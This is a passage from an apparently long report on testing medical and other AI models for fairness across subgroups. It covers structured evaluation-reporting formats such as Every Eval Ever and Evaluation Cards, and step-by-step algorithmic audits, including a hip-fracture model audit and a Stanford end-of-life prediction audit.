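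Bernhardt and colleagues reply that differences in age and prevalence could also produce the gap. In one of the collections, 7% to 9% of white, Asian and Black women over 40 had no finding, compared with 14% to 21% of those under 40. Bernhardt and colleagues would expect a single threshold for everyone to lead to more missed disease among the young. Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) also object that the study did not deal with confounding, in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

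Biased labels are harder to correct than differences in prevalence. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each collection at random into training and test sets, so any underdiagnosis by doctors would be in the labels of both. They acknowledge that clinical records are not an unbiased standard. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and in one collection its "no finding" labels agreed only moderately with those of radiologists. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude only that this test could not settle whether the models were fair. They consider relabelling the images the most effective remedy for biased labels, and perhaps the only one.

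### When some people are missing from the data

Sampling can mislead testers in a similar way. If the records in the first screening example were missing half of the ill people in group B because they never saw a doctor, the people in group B with the sign would include 150 who are ill and 200 who are healthy. A model that takes group as an input would estimate their risk at 43% instead of 60%. The estimate would look right when testers checked it on other records from the same source, because 43% of these people would be ill in those records too. With a threshold of 50%, the model would flag nobody in group B.

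Not every gap in the sample causes this problem. Pfohl and colleagues show that if a person's chance of being in the data depends only on the model's inputs or on group membership, the best model that uses both still predicts correctly for the whole population. If that chance depends on the outcome together with either of them, as in this example, correct predictions are not guaranteed. The weighted tests don't solve the problem, because they use the same records. Solving it requires knowing how people came to be in the data.

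### Measures that cannot all be equal

Developers also can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once. The definitions of the measures imply this formula:

false positive rate = prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × sensitivity

If two groups have different prevalence but the same precision and sensitivity, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false alarms or finds no cases. In the first screening example, prevalence is 20% in group A and 35% in group B. If the model had 60% precision and 60% sensitivity in both groups, its false positive rate would be 10% in group A and about 22% in group B.

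This conflict was behind the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the news organisation ProPublica accused the program of racial discrimination because its error rates differed by race. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending for every race. Later work proved that a program cannot meet both standards except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal reoffending rates across groups.

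Forcing one measure to be equal across groups can cause more false alarms or more missed cases. To raise sensitivity in group A from 60% to group B's 86%, the screening programme would have to flag about 514 of the 800 people without the sign, of whom only 51 would be ill. To lower group B's sensitivity to 60%, it would have to ignore 150 people with the sign, of whom 90 would be ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt that making a model worse for one group for the sake of equality is ethically desirable. They also note that separate thresholds for each group are hard to set when groups are small or people's membership is unclear.

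### Why the raw gap still matters

Explaining a gap doesn't help the people it disadvantages. An ill person in group A is almost three times as likely to be missed as one in group B, even though this is only because the sign is rarer in group A. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues make the same point about their X-ray models. If a model misses disease more often in Black patients because the disease is less common among them, those patients are still at a disadvantage.

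Gaps between subgroups can be large. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a difference of about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 in how often a newer model missed disease on chest X-rays. Differences in disease prevalence may explain part of that gap, but a hospital that uses the model to decide which patients to see first needs to know the full gap.

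*Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* describes an algorithm that systematically underdiagnosed children from marginalised groups. The researchers think it failed some fairness tests mainly because autism was so common in their sample. They still tell practitioners to keep the bias in mind and use their own judgement for each child.

Raw and adjusted results are useful for different decisions. A clinic whose patients are mostly like group A should look at the raw sensitivity of 60% and may decide it needs another test for people without the sign. A developer trying to improve the model should look at the adjusted result, which suggests that more training data from group A won't help and that the model needs a new input.

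Pfohl and colleagues limit their argument to cases where accurate predictions benefit every group. They stress that fairness depends on what people do with a model's predictions, so even an accurate model can cause harm.

### What a card should report

Pfohl and colleagues recommend publishing weighted results alongside the ordinary breakdown, and choosing the control variables based on what experts know about how the data arose. A model card should therefore first give the raw results for each subgroup, with the number of cases and the prevalence, so that readers can see how much of a difference in precision or accuracy to expect from prevalence alone. It should then give the weighted results, with the control variables and the reason for choosing them.

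The card should also state the assumptions behind both sets of figures:

- whether the model uses group membership as an input, since this changes which gaps to expect
- who or what produced the labels, and whether they could be less reliable for some groups
- how people came to be in the test data, and who is likely to be missing
- whether the label is the outcome that matters or a substitute for it, such as cost for health

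In the card for the first screening example, developers would report sensitivities of 60% and 86% and note that the gap closes when group B has the same share of people with the sign as group A. They would also note that this explanation holds only if the records identify ill people equally well in both groups. They can test that assumption by having experts recheck a sample of diagnoses from each group without seeing the model's output, and they should include the results in the card.

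## Structured evaluation reports and what published ones leave out

The developers of the screening model could put all of this in ordinary prose, as most developers do in their model cards. A careful reader can learn a lot from such a card, but a program can't reliably pick out the sensitivity for one group. A structured report puts each piece of information in a field with a fixed name and kind of content, such as "number of cases: 100".

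### Free text and fixed fields

Suppose a hospital wants a fracture model that works on small children. If developers publish only free text, hospital staff have to open every card and look for a passage about children. With fixed fields, a search could return every model that has a result for children under five based on at least 50 fractures. The hospital could compare these models because it would know which measure, threshold and test set each developer used. If a figure looked odd, staff could follow a link to the test data or the log of the run.

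Software can also check a structured record before anyone relies on it. It can reject a sensitivity of 105%, flag a sensitivity of 85% when the model found 8 of 10 fractures, or find another record that gives a different value for the same test. But it can't determine whether the test was good, and fixed fields are poorly suited to recording reasons and doubts, such as why a developer didn't test by skin type. A useful card therefore needs both structured fields and written explanation.

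According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, each card on the model-sharing site is a text file with a block of structured data at the top and free text below. The block can include the model's languages, licence and training datasets, and users can filter the site's models by these entries.

### Test results on Hugging Face

The same block can hold test results. In the older format, a developer enters the task, the dataset, the measure, the value and the source. For example, an entry for the language model Yi-34B gives a score of 64.59 on a set of science questions, with a public leaderboard as the source. ND-CRANE's *Hugging Face Model Cards* reproduces a template with optional entries for part of a dataset, such as the French recordings in a speech collection. A developer could use these entries to report results by language.

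Hugging Face has since introduced a simpler format as part of Community Evals, a feature described in InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). Each result is a short entry in a file stored with the model, and the site copies it to a leaderboard on the benchmark's page. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* lists only the dataset, the task and the value as required. The date, a link to the source and notes on the setup are optional. Anyone can propose a result for any model, and the site labels it "community" until the model's owner accepts it. A "verified" badge means the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service.

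The simpler format has no fields for a confidence interval, the number of cases or the unit. Hugging Face's two sample entries have values of 20.90 and 0.412. The first is evidently a percentage and the second a fraction, so a program that compared the raw numbers would get the wrong result. Owners can also reject or hide other people's results on their model's page, according to EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, a guide from a network of researchers who study AI testing.

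### EvalCards

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and proposes a short standard form for general-purpose models. Developers list the kinds of input and output and the languages they tested, along with the benchmark, measure, score and prompting method for each ability. The form also has space for safety tests, outside risk assessments and the tests that EU law requires of some models.

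The researchers tried to fill in the form for three models using public documents and entered "N.A" where they could not find the information. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, they found scores on 13 benchmarks but could not determine the measure used for any of them. One of the 13 scores was a single figure for speech translation across 21 languages. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, the announcement mentioned 119 languages in the training data but did not make clear which ones the company had tested, so the researchers had to work out a list of 63 from the benchmarks.

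The safety score of 80.6 for OLMo 2, a more openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, was an average over six datasets, so readers could not tell whether the model did badly on toxicity, bias or something else. The researchers found no specific safety results for the other two models, and no outside risk assessment for any of the three. Three cards are too few to establish how common these gaps are, but they illustrate how much work it takes to reconstruct a report after release.

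### Every Eval Ever

EvalCards is mainly for human readers, while Every Eval Ever, which the EvalEval Coalition launched in February 2026, is a format and public database for software to read. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for it with LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model. The model's reported score on the knowledge test MMLU was 63.7 in one place and 48.8 in another because the testers had used different evaluation software.

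Each record covers one test run of one model and has up to five parts:

- Source: who published the result, and whether the tester was the model's developer or an outsider.
- Model: its name and developer, and how the tester accessed it.
- Settings: for example the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words.
- Results: the score, the measure and its range, whether lower is better, and optionally a confidence interval.
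- Individual cases: an optional second file with each question, answer and score.

Contributors to the database can leave most fields empty. A program checks that the required fields are present and that entries have the right type. Accepted records stay unchanged, and contributors publish corrections separately. If two testers report different scores for a model, as happened with LLaMA, the database keeps both scores and the context for each. In May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models.

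When two evaluations of a model give different average scores, the file of individual cases can show why. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 tests from Stanford's HELM project on three models and compared each case's score with the official one. On one reasoning test, the official answers from Pythia, one of the models, were blank and had scored zero. The new run produced real answers with low scores. The official score therefore reflected a technical fault in producing the answers as well as the model's ability.

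A converter can also send results from this database to Hugging Face, with a link back to the full record. According to the EvalEval Coalition, the converter first looks for existing scores for the same model and task and flags any that differ.

### Evaluation Cards: five levels and four signals

In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combine these test records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. Their website presents the result in a detailed version for researchers and a plain-language version for readers such as policymakers.

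Much of the work is establishing exactly what each score refers to. A claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is ambiguous, because several tests go by that name. Evaluation Cards therefore places every score on a path with up to five levels:

| Level | Meaning | In the MATH example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Benchmarks with a shared subject or origin | MATH |
| Composite | A published collection of several benchmarks | Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models |
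| Benchmark | One test with its own data and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of that test | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The site then calculates four signals. The reproducibility signal flags results that lack the information needed to repeat the test. For ordinary tests, that information is the temperature and the maximum answer length. For agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, it also includes the evaluation software, the plan and the limits on the run.

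The completeness signal measures how well the database describes a benchmark, including its purpose, data, scoring and limitations:

completeness = sum of the scores for 28 fields ÷ 28

A filled field scores 1 and an empty one 0. If a field has four parts and two of them are filled, it scores 0.5.

The provenance signal identifies whether a result comes from the model's developer, an outsider or both, and lists risks associated with the benchmark. The comparability signal looks for conflicting scores for the same model, test and measure. It warns readers if:

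(highest score − lowest score) ÷ range of the measure > 5%

Three sources give MMLU-Pro scores of 76.4%, 70.4% and 12.0% for QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model. The highest and lowest differ by 64.4 points, so the warning appears. None of these figures is a sound basis for choosing a model until the reader finds out what went wrong. But the 5% limit doesn't account for chance. On a test with 30 questions, two more right answers would exceed it.

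The site gives no grades and sets no pass mark. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may still present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, although the score only measures how completely the evaluation is documented.

### A record for one subgroup result

None of these formats was designed around subgroup results. The table below shows what a record for one subgroup result could contain, using the example of the fracture model and its ten fractures in small children. The name, threshold and other details are invented. The last two columns show whether Hugging Face's newer format and Every Eval Ever have a suitable field.

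| Field | Sample entry | Hugging Face | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Fracture model 2.1 | Only through the model's page | Yes |
| Test data | 1,000 X-rays from one hospital, version 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Factor | Age | No | No |
| Subgroup | Under 5 years | No | No |
| Source of the subgroup label | Date of birth in the hospital's records | No | No |
| Number of cases | 10 fractures | No | Yes |
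| Measure | Sensitivity | Set by the benchmark | Yes |
| Operating point | Flag the image if the score is at least 0.40 | No | No |
| Value | 80% (8 of 10) | Yes | Yes |
| 95% confidence interval | 49% to 94% (Wilson) | No | Yes |
| Who ran the test | The developer | Optional, as a source | Yes |

This record is complete, but its interval is so wide that readers learn very little about how well the model works on small children. This is a good reason to make the number of cases and the interval compulsory. A search for models with at least 80% sensitivity in small children would return this one, and the hospital could tell only from those two fields that the result is unreliable.

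The number of cases also needs a precise definition. Every Eval Ever has a field for the number of samples, but a contributor could count either all the X-rays of small children or only the ten with fractures, which are used to calculate sensitivity.

Every Eval Ever lets contributors add their own details, so a developer could record the factor, the subgroup and the threshold. But one developer might write "age: under 5" and another "paediatric", and a search for one would miss the other. The format needs agreed names for common factors and a standard way to write age bands.

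EvalCards lists languages but has no fields for other subgroups, the number of cases or an interval. Evaluation Cards takes its results from Every Eval Ever, so it has the same gaps. It also covers only language models, which would exclude the fracture model.

The "split" level in Evaluation Cards usually divides a benchmark by content, such as algebra and geometry, or by programming language, not by population subgroup. A score for algebra therefore doesn't show which users get wrong answers. Splits by human language come closer to population subgroups.

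Splits also handle results for combinations of factors poorly. Each split is one branch of a benchmark, but an X-ray of an older man belongs to the subgroups "older", "male" and "older men" at once. A developer could enter all three as splits, but software could not detect that the third combines the first two.

If the file of individual cases includes each patient's age and sex, anyone can calculate the results for older men, even if the developer never did. Every Eval Ever already allows labels for each case, such as its subject or difficulty. But hospitals often can't publish patient data, so they would still need to report subgroup results themselves.

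### How complete published reports are

Researchers had found gaps in model cards well before these formats existed. Bhat and colleagues, in a study of documentation practice first released in 2022, found a substantial gap between public model cards and the original proposal. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently. They most often left out the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact, so many cards lacked the part meant to show where a model fails.

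The figures from Evaluation Cards are newer and cover test results instead of whole cards. By June 2026, the database held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues report three main findings:

- 96.5% of the results lacked at least one field needed to repeat the test, after grouping by model, test and measure.
- The median completeness of a benchmark's documentation was 10.7%.
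- Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of a model and a benchmark.

The first figure mostly reflects two settings. The maximum answer length was missing for 95.6% of the results and the temperature for 93.9%. For agents, the plan and limits were always missing. But an empty database field does not prove that nobody published the information. If a developer gave the temperature in a technical report and a program copied only the score from a leaderboard, the field would be blank.

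The percentage also depends on which results and settings the site counts. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* gives 78% for a larger collection of 134,652 grouped results. According to the coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the site now asks developers to disclose seven items, including the reasoning budget and the number of attempts. The two percentages therefore don't show whether reporting has improved.

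Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) found evidence of this gap in 55 papers on systems that use language models in several steps. Of these papers, 75% lacked information on how the researchers had controlled randomness, and 61% lacked a record of the intermediate steps.

Developers' own results were the least well documented. Reuel and colleagues compared 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers' contained none. Outsiders may have an advantage if more of their records come directly from evaluation software, which logs the settings automatically.

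The 10.7% median measures how completely benchmarks are documented, not model cards, and corresponds to three of the 28 fields. The project relies on software that drafts a description of each benchmark from its published documents, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had such a description. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description had 93% completeness, and the rest had 11%. The median is therefore low mainly because two thirds of the benchmarks had no description in the database yet. Some of their creators may have documented them thoroughly in a paper.

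The third finding matters because organisations often report different scores for the same model, and readers can't discover the conflict when only one has reported. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model and test, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Results that came only from the developer were most common for agents (15.1%) and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

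Matching errors could distort both numbers. The same benchmark can appear under many names, and in a check of 200 benchmark names, the software matched only 77.4% correctly. It misses a second report when it treats one benchmark as two, and it finds a conflict that doesn't exist when it treats two benchmarks as one.

None of the three figures measures how often developers break down results by groups of people. A report could have every field that Evaluation Cards checks and still contain nothing on unequal performance. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* found nothing on unequal performance in about two thirds of the release reports it covered.

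### The burden of filling in forms

Critics usually object that structured reports create work and that people don't fill them in. Reuel and colleagues largely agree, noting that developers have not widely adopted manual forms and checklists, which they argue duplicate work that already goes into model and system cards. Most proposed formats, including Audit Cards for outside audits, have no software to collect the information.

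Subgroup results would take much more work to report. Five factors with four levels each give 20 single-factor results and 1,024 combinations of all five. With the 11 fields in the sample record, the combinations alone would need more than 11,000 entries for one measure, too many to type by hand.

Early efforts tried to make cards easier to write. Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell (2022), in *Model Card Guidebook*, offered a new template, a version with instructions for each section, and a tool for people who don't program. Bhat and colleagues built a tool that prompts data scientists to document a model, especially the ethical questions, while developing it, and found in a laboratory study that it helped. But in the analysis of 32,111 cards, which came out after both efforts, the evaluation section was still among the least filled out.

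Another approach is to ask developers for less. Hugging Face requires only three items, and Dhar and colleagues want a form that is easy to write and doesn't force small developers to run expensive tests. Developers are then more likely to report something, but they can leave out the number of cases and the interval.

Every Eval Ever removes most of the manual data entry. Its converters fill in fields from the logs of three widely used evaluation programs, and contributors have written more converters for public leaderboards. The converters can fill in only information that the source contains. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field was filled, giving equal weight to each of the 31 source formats. The model's name was always present, but the number of cases was present only 30% of the time and the temperature 23%.

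Evaluation Cards uses a language model to draft descriptions of benchmarks, then a program to check the drafts against the sources. The check can catch false statements but not important omissions. For test results, the project shows readers missing fields as blanks and does not estimate the values. The EvalEval Coalition treats an empty field as "a claim not made". Reuel and colleagues hope the visible gaps will put pressure on developers, but have not yet tested whether they do.

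Some evidence suggests that documentation benefits the developers who write it. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate association with more weekly downloads. Better documentation can also save others the cost of repeating a test. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the amount depends heavily on the model's price. Under their assumptions, it would be only about $4,000 with the lowest price they consider and no AI grader.

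The most promising approach to recording subgroup results is to have the evaluation software do it. If the test set includes each patient's age, the program that calculates the overall sensitivity can also calculate it for every age band, add the number of fractures and the interval, and save the threshold. The developer then has to label the test set once, instead of filling in a form for every subgroup and every new version of the model.

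## How an audit is carried out, step by step

To decide whether to use the fracture model on small children, a hospital needs more than a complete record of its results for them. Staff also need to know whether a doctor looks at the X-rays the model clears, and what happens to a child whose fracture nobody sees. Auditors try to answer such questions, and their work ends in a decision about the model.

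### Five stages

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a procedure for companies to audit their own AI products before release. Five of the nine authors had also worked on the original model card proposal. The procedure has five stages, and each leaves a trail of documents:

| Stage | What the auditors start from | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The product plan and the company's stated principles | An ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact |
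| Mapping | Existing documents and the people who built the product | A map of who is responsible for what, interview notes and a first list of possible failures |
| Artifact collection | Model cards, datasheets and design documents | A checklist showing which documents exist |
| Testing | The documents and the ranked list of failures | Test results and a chart of risks |
| Reflection | The test results and the aims from the first stage | A plan for fixing problems, a full file of the audit and a summary report |

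Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two invented clients. One wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

In scoping, the auditors ask what the product is for, who it could affect and how similar products have turned out. They barely examine the system itself. A bad smile detector would annoy or exclude some customers, while a bad screening tool could contribute to a child's death or break up a family. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and people from marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

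In the mapping stage, the auditors interview the engineers and begin a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a standard method in aerospace and other safety-critical industries. They work through the design, list the ways it could fail and consider the effects of each failure. For the photo booth, they list customers who express happiness differently, such as some autistic people, and customers from cultures with other norms about smiling. For the screening tool, false alarms could overwhelm staff and separate families, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The interviews also help uncover decisions that the engineers made without discussing them, such as whether to accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

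During artifact collection, the auditors gather the model card and a datasheet, which describes how a dataset was made and what it contains. If documents are missing, the auditors can write them or make the product team do so. The photo booth's card is the sample card for the smile detector by Mitchell and colleagues. Reading it, the auditors notice that somebody could mistake a smile for a sign of happiness. The datasheet for the celebrity photos shows that only about 22% of the people were over 46. Both documents help the auditors decide what to test, but neither is enough to decide whether the booth can go on sale.

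The auditors then test the risks, starting with the most serious. They use adversarial testing, which means choosing inputs likely to provoke the failures on their list. For the screening tool, they would run varied family profiles to find out whether the model had learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. They rate each risk as high, medium or low by combining its severity with how often the failure occurred in the tests.

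At the reflection stage, the auditors and engineers agree on what to change. The photo-booth company could retrain the model on more varied pictures and leave the automatic trigger off until a customer turns it on. The auditors might recommend delaying or cancelling the screening tool. Managers then decide whether to go ahead, and somebody tracks the promised fixes.

Because both clients are invented, the examples don't show whether the procedure finds more failures than ordinary testing. Raji and colleagues also give no figure for how close to equal a model's performance across subgroups must be. They point out that safety engineers usually define a level of risk they will tolerate, and suggest that something similar could be developed for ethical risks.

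### The medical version

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapted the five stages for hospitals as well as developers. A hospital usually can't change a model it has bought, but it can change how staff use it.

During scoping, the auditors write short statements of the model's intended use and intended impact. For example, the intended use of a hip-fracture model is to detect fractures on X-rays so that staff can admit the patient and book further scans if necessary. Its intended impact is faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. The auditors also name any outcomes so bad they should never happen, comparable in severity to operating on the wrong limb.

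In mapping, the auditors follow a patient through the hospital. They look for anything that could spoil an image before it reaches the model, and for people who could catch an error afterwards. Then they give each possible failure a risk priority number, which combines up to three scores for how severe the effects would be, how often the failure is likely to occur, and how well existing checks would detect it in time.

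The hip-fracture audit scored each failure only on severity and occurrence, from 1 to 4, because staff could not easily detect most of the failures in their normal work. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death and an extreme loss of trust, and 1 meant no injury and no need to intervene. An occurrence of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant at most once in six months.

Liu and colleagues warn that the number only ranks risks for attention and can't show whether a model is safe. Suppose the auditors multiply the severity score by the frequency score, as engineers often do. A failure that could kill a patient but occurs at most once in six months scores 4 × 1 = 4. A harmless failure that occurs several times a day scores 1 × 4 = 4, so auditors who looked only at the product would treat the two alike.

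During artifact collection, auditors can get basic facts about the model's design, version and developers from a model card. They also need earlier test results, a datasheet and a diagram of how the software processes images, including which ones it discards. Liu and colleagues give low priority to obtaining the complete training data, because a model can make almost no errors on those data and still do badly in a hospital. Auditors can usually do without the model's code too, as long as they can submit new cases and see the outputs.

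Liu and colleagues consider testing the most important stage, apart from acting on the results, and the hardest to standardise. They recommend a combination of methods:

- Exploratory error analysis: the auditors look at every known error for common features and for surprising mistakes. It helps to have correctly classified cases for comparison.
- Subgroup testing: the auditors compare results by patient characteristics, such as age, and by features specific to the task, such as chest drains. Someone often has to label the task-specific features first, and the risk ranking helps to decide which labels are worth the effort.
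- Adversarial testing: the auditors collect or simulate especially difficult cases, or alter an input to see how the output changes. In one such test, researchers showed that left and right markers and the position of the shoulders could mislead a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays.

A correct answer can also count as an error if the model clearly reached it in a flawed way, because the same flaw is likely to cause mistakes later. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) applies a similar idea to clinical AI systems that make a series of decisions about a patient. Its auditing method rates each decision for potential harm, using only the evidence available at that point, so a dangerous step counts even if the final diagnosis is correct. The auditors then return to the first failure that someone could have acted on, give the system corrective feedback and check whether its later decisions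 become safer.

After the tests, developers and hospitals have different options. A developer can retrain the model with more examples of the cases it gets wrong, move the threshold, or narrow the intended use. Regulators may need to review the model again if the changes are large. A hospital can have a doctor check the model's answers, stop using it for some patients, or withdraw it. The hospital can also agree on a minimum performance level in advance and switch the model off if results fall below it.

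Staff can exclude a subgroup only if they can recognise its members before the model processes their images. Liu and colleagues also worry that exclusion could create a two-tier service, in which some groups receive worse care. Withdrawing the model is also risky if a hospital depends on it, so the auditors should compare the harm from stopping suddenly with the harm from continuing to use it.

### The hip-fracture audit

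The worked example behind this framework is *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2022). The University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) reports that the researchers had trained a model on over 45,000 X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital's emergency department to find hip fractures. Doctors miss about one in ten suspected hip fractures on the first X-ray, and those patients need another scan.

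The researchers first compared the model with five radiologists on X-rays from the same hospital, then tested it on images from Stanford University Medical Center in California, MobiHealthNews reported. In Adelaide, the model's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists. It found 95.5% of the fractures, while the best radiologist found 94.5%. Its specificity was 99.5%, compared with 97% for the radiologists. A model card with these figures would make the model look ready for use.

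At Stanford, the AUC was still 0.980, but sensitivity at the threshold chosen in Adelaide fell to 75%. The model still gave most fractures higher scores than intact hips, but a quarter of the fractures scored below the threshold. A hospital that bought the model because of its AUC and kept the original threshold would have missed 25 fractures in every 100, instead of four or five. A lower threshold would probably have solved much of the problem, but choosing one requires labelled X-rays from the new hospital.

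The auditors found nothing unusual in the subgroups they had planned in advance. They found the other problems by looking at the errors one at a time. The model had missed an extremely obvious fracture, and several of its errors involved abnormal bones or joints, for example in patients with Paget's disease, which deforms the bones. The auditors then labelled every abnormal hip in the test set. The model had got three of the six wrong, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% for the whole test set.

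Three errors in six cases is very little evidence that the true error rate is 50%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 19% to 81%, and an auditor would need almost 100 abnormal hips to estimate the rate to within ten points. Still, the pattern is unlikely to be pure chance. If the true error rate for these hips were 2.5%, three or more errors in six cases would occur about three times in 10,000. The auditors chose the group after seeing the errors, so that figure understates the probability of finding such a pattern by chance. But even if they could have noticed any of 100 such groups, the probability that at least one would show a pattern this extreme by chance would be only about 3%.

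Liu, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues answer that this kind of testing is meant to find groups that may be at high risk, and that auditors should then confirm the risk in a large enough sample. In this case, the recommendation was that the hospital monitor false alarms in patients with deformed hips and, if further cases confirm the problem, consider excluding these patients from the model's intended use.

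Missing the obvious fracture is worrying for a different reason, which is that a model can make mistakes a radiologist probably wouldn't. Liu and colleagues report that 60% to 70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, for example when a sign is subtle or the reader stops looking after finding something else. Because a model's mistakes can be quite different, a hospital can't assume that it is as safe as a radiologist with the same error rate. A doctor would probably notice an obvious fracture on looking at the image, but if the hospital used the model to decide whose X-ray to read first, the patient might wait for hours.

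### Choosing patients for conversations about dying

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit at Stanford's hospital and clinics. Doctors there wanted help choosing which seriously ill patients to talk to about the care they would want near the end of life. They considered two models that predict whether a patient will die within about a year, one from Epic, a medical records software company, and one developed by Stanford.

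The researchers didn't want to wait a year or more to see who died, so they asked doctors the "surprise question": would you be surprised if this patient died within one year (two years in primary care)? If the doctor answered no, the patient counted as a positive case. This standard is uncertain, since the question's sensitivity for actual deaths ranged from 12% to 93% in 16 earlier studies.

The most striking result came from patients in hospital with cancer. These are the figures for the Epic model, where "Hispanic" means Hispanic or Latino patients whose race the records gave as "Other":

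| | Positive cases | Flagged by the model | Sensitivity | Positive cases ÷ predicted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 105 | 28 | 27% | 3.0 |
| Hispanic patients | 22 | 2 | 9% | 6.9 |
| Hispanic men | 13 | 0 | 0% | 9.0 |
| Hispanic women | 9 | 2 | 22% | 5.2 |

A breakdown by sex alone showed no significant difference, so Lu and colleagues present the result as an argument for testing combinations of factors.

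The evidence for the gap in sensitivity is weaker than it looks. The researchers' bootstrap interval for Hispanic men ran from 0% to 0%, because every resample of 13 misses contains only misses. A Wilson interval runs from 0% to 23%. An exact test comparing Hispanic patients with all the others gives a p-value of about 0.06, and for Hispanic men it is about 0.02. Neither value is corrected for the many other subgroups in the audit. Some patients also appear more than once because they returned to hospital, so the data contain less independent information than the counts suggest.

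The audit wasn't designed to detect such a gap. The researchers had calculated in advance that they needed 19 cancer patients to check the model's overall calibration. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 27% to 9% would take about 73 positive cases in each group.

The last column of the table gives better evidence, because it uses the model's risk estimates and not just whether each patient was above the threshold. A ratio above 1 is not surprising by itself, because a doctor who wouldn't be surprised by a death doesn't necessarily expect it. But the ratio for Hispanic cancer patients was more than twice the overall ratio, and the confidence intervals were far apart. The same gap did not appear on the general hospital wards, where the ratio was 2.0 for Hispanic patients and 2.5 overall, or in primary care, where it was 4.2 and 4.1, though both settings had few positive cases among Hispanic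 patients.

The audit also cannot show whether the model underestimated the risk for Hispanic patients or the doctors overestimated it. Lu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because the share of positive cases among Hispanic cancer patients was close to the average. The study's records of race and ethnicity were also unreliable.

Stanford's own model found 70 of 79 positive cases among the cancer patients, or 89%. But it flagged 75% of the patients, compared with 21% for Epic's model, and its specificity was 57%, compared with 91% for Epic's. Doctors could see the Stanford model's flag when they answered the surprise question, and one of them sometimes consulted it for patients with rarer cancers, which would make the model look better than it was.

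Lu and colleagues presented the results to staff involved in the decision and received ten survey responses. All ten respondents said that a model's overall and subgroup performance would affect whether they used it. The respondents had also co-written the paper, so they may have valued the audit more than other doctors would.

### What an audit costs

The Stanford audit took 145 hours of staff time for primary care, 88 for cancer patients and 111 for the general wards, or 115 on average. It lasted eight to ten months in each setting, mostly because people were busy or slow to reply.

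Much of the work had little to do with statistics. In primary care, the researchers spent 25 hours asking doctors for their judgements and another 26 organising chocolates to encourage them to respond, and 70 of the 79 did. The doctors spent about six hours in total answering the questions. The cancer audit took less time, partly because two doctors on the research team judged their own patients.

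Among the hospital patients, the researchers also lost about a quarter of the doctors' answers for the Epic model and almost half for the Stanford model, because those answers had no matching prediction or patient data. If the patients left out differed from the rest, the results could be misleading.

Lu and colleagues estimate that they could repeat the audit in about 75 hours per setting, now that they have written the software and worked out the procedure. At that rate, a hospital that audited 20 models a year would need 1,500 hours, close to a full-time job for one person. The researchers suggest including the cost of auditing in the budget of any care programme that uses a model, just as hospitals already pay for the model's computing.

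That estimate assumes a hospital with well-organised data and experienced researchers. According to Liu and colleagues, an auditor needs medical, statistical and computing skills that standard medical training doesn't teach together. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that imaging departments appoint a radiologist who can audit their AI systems regularly, but few doctors have the necessary training.

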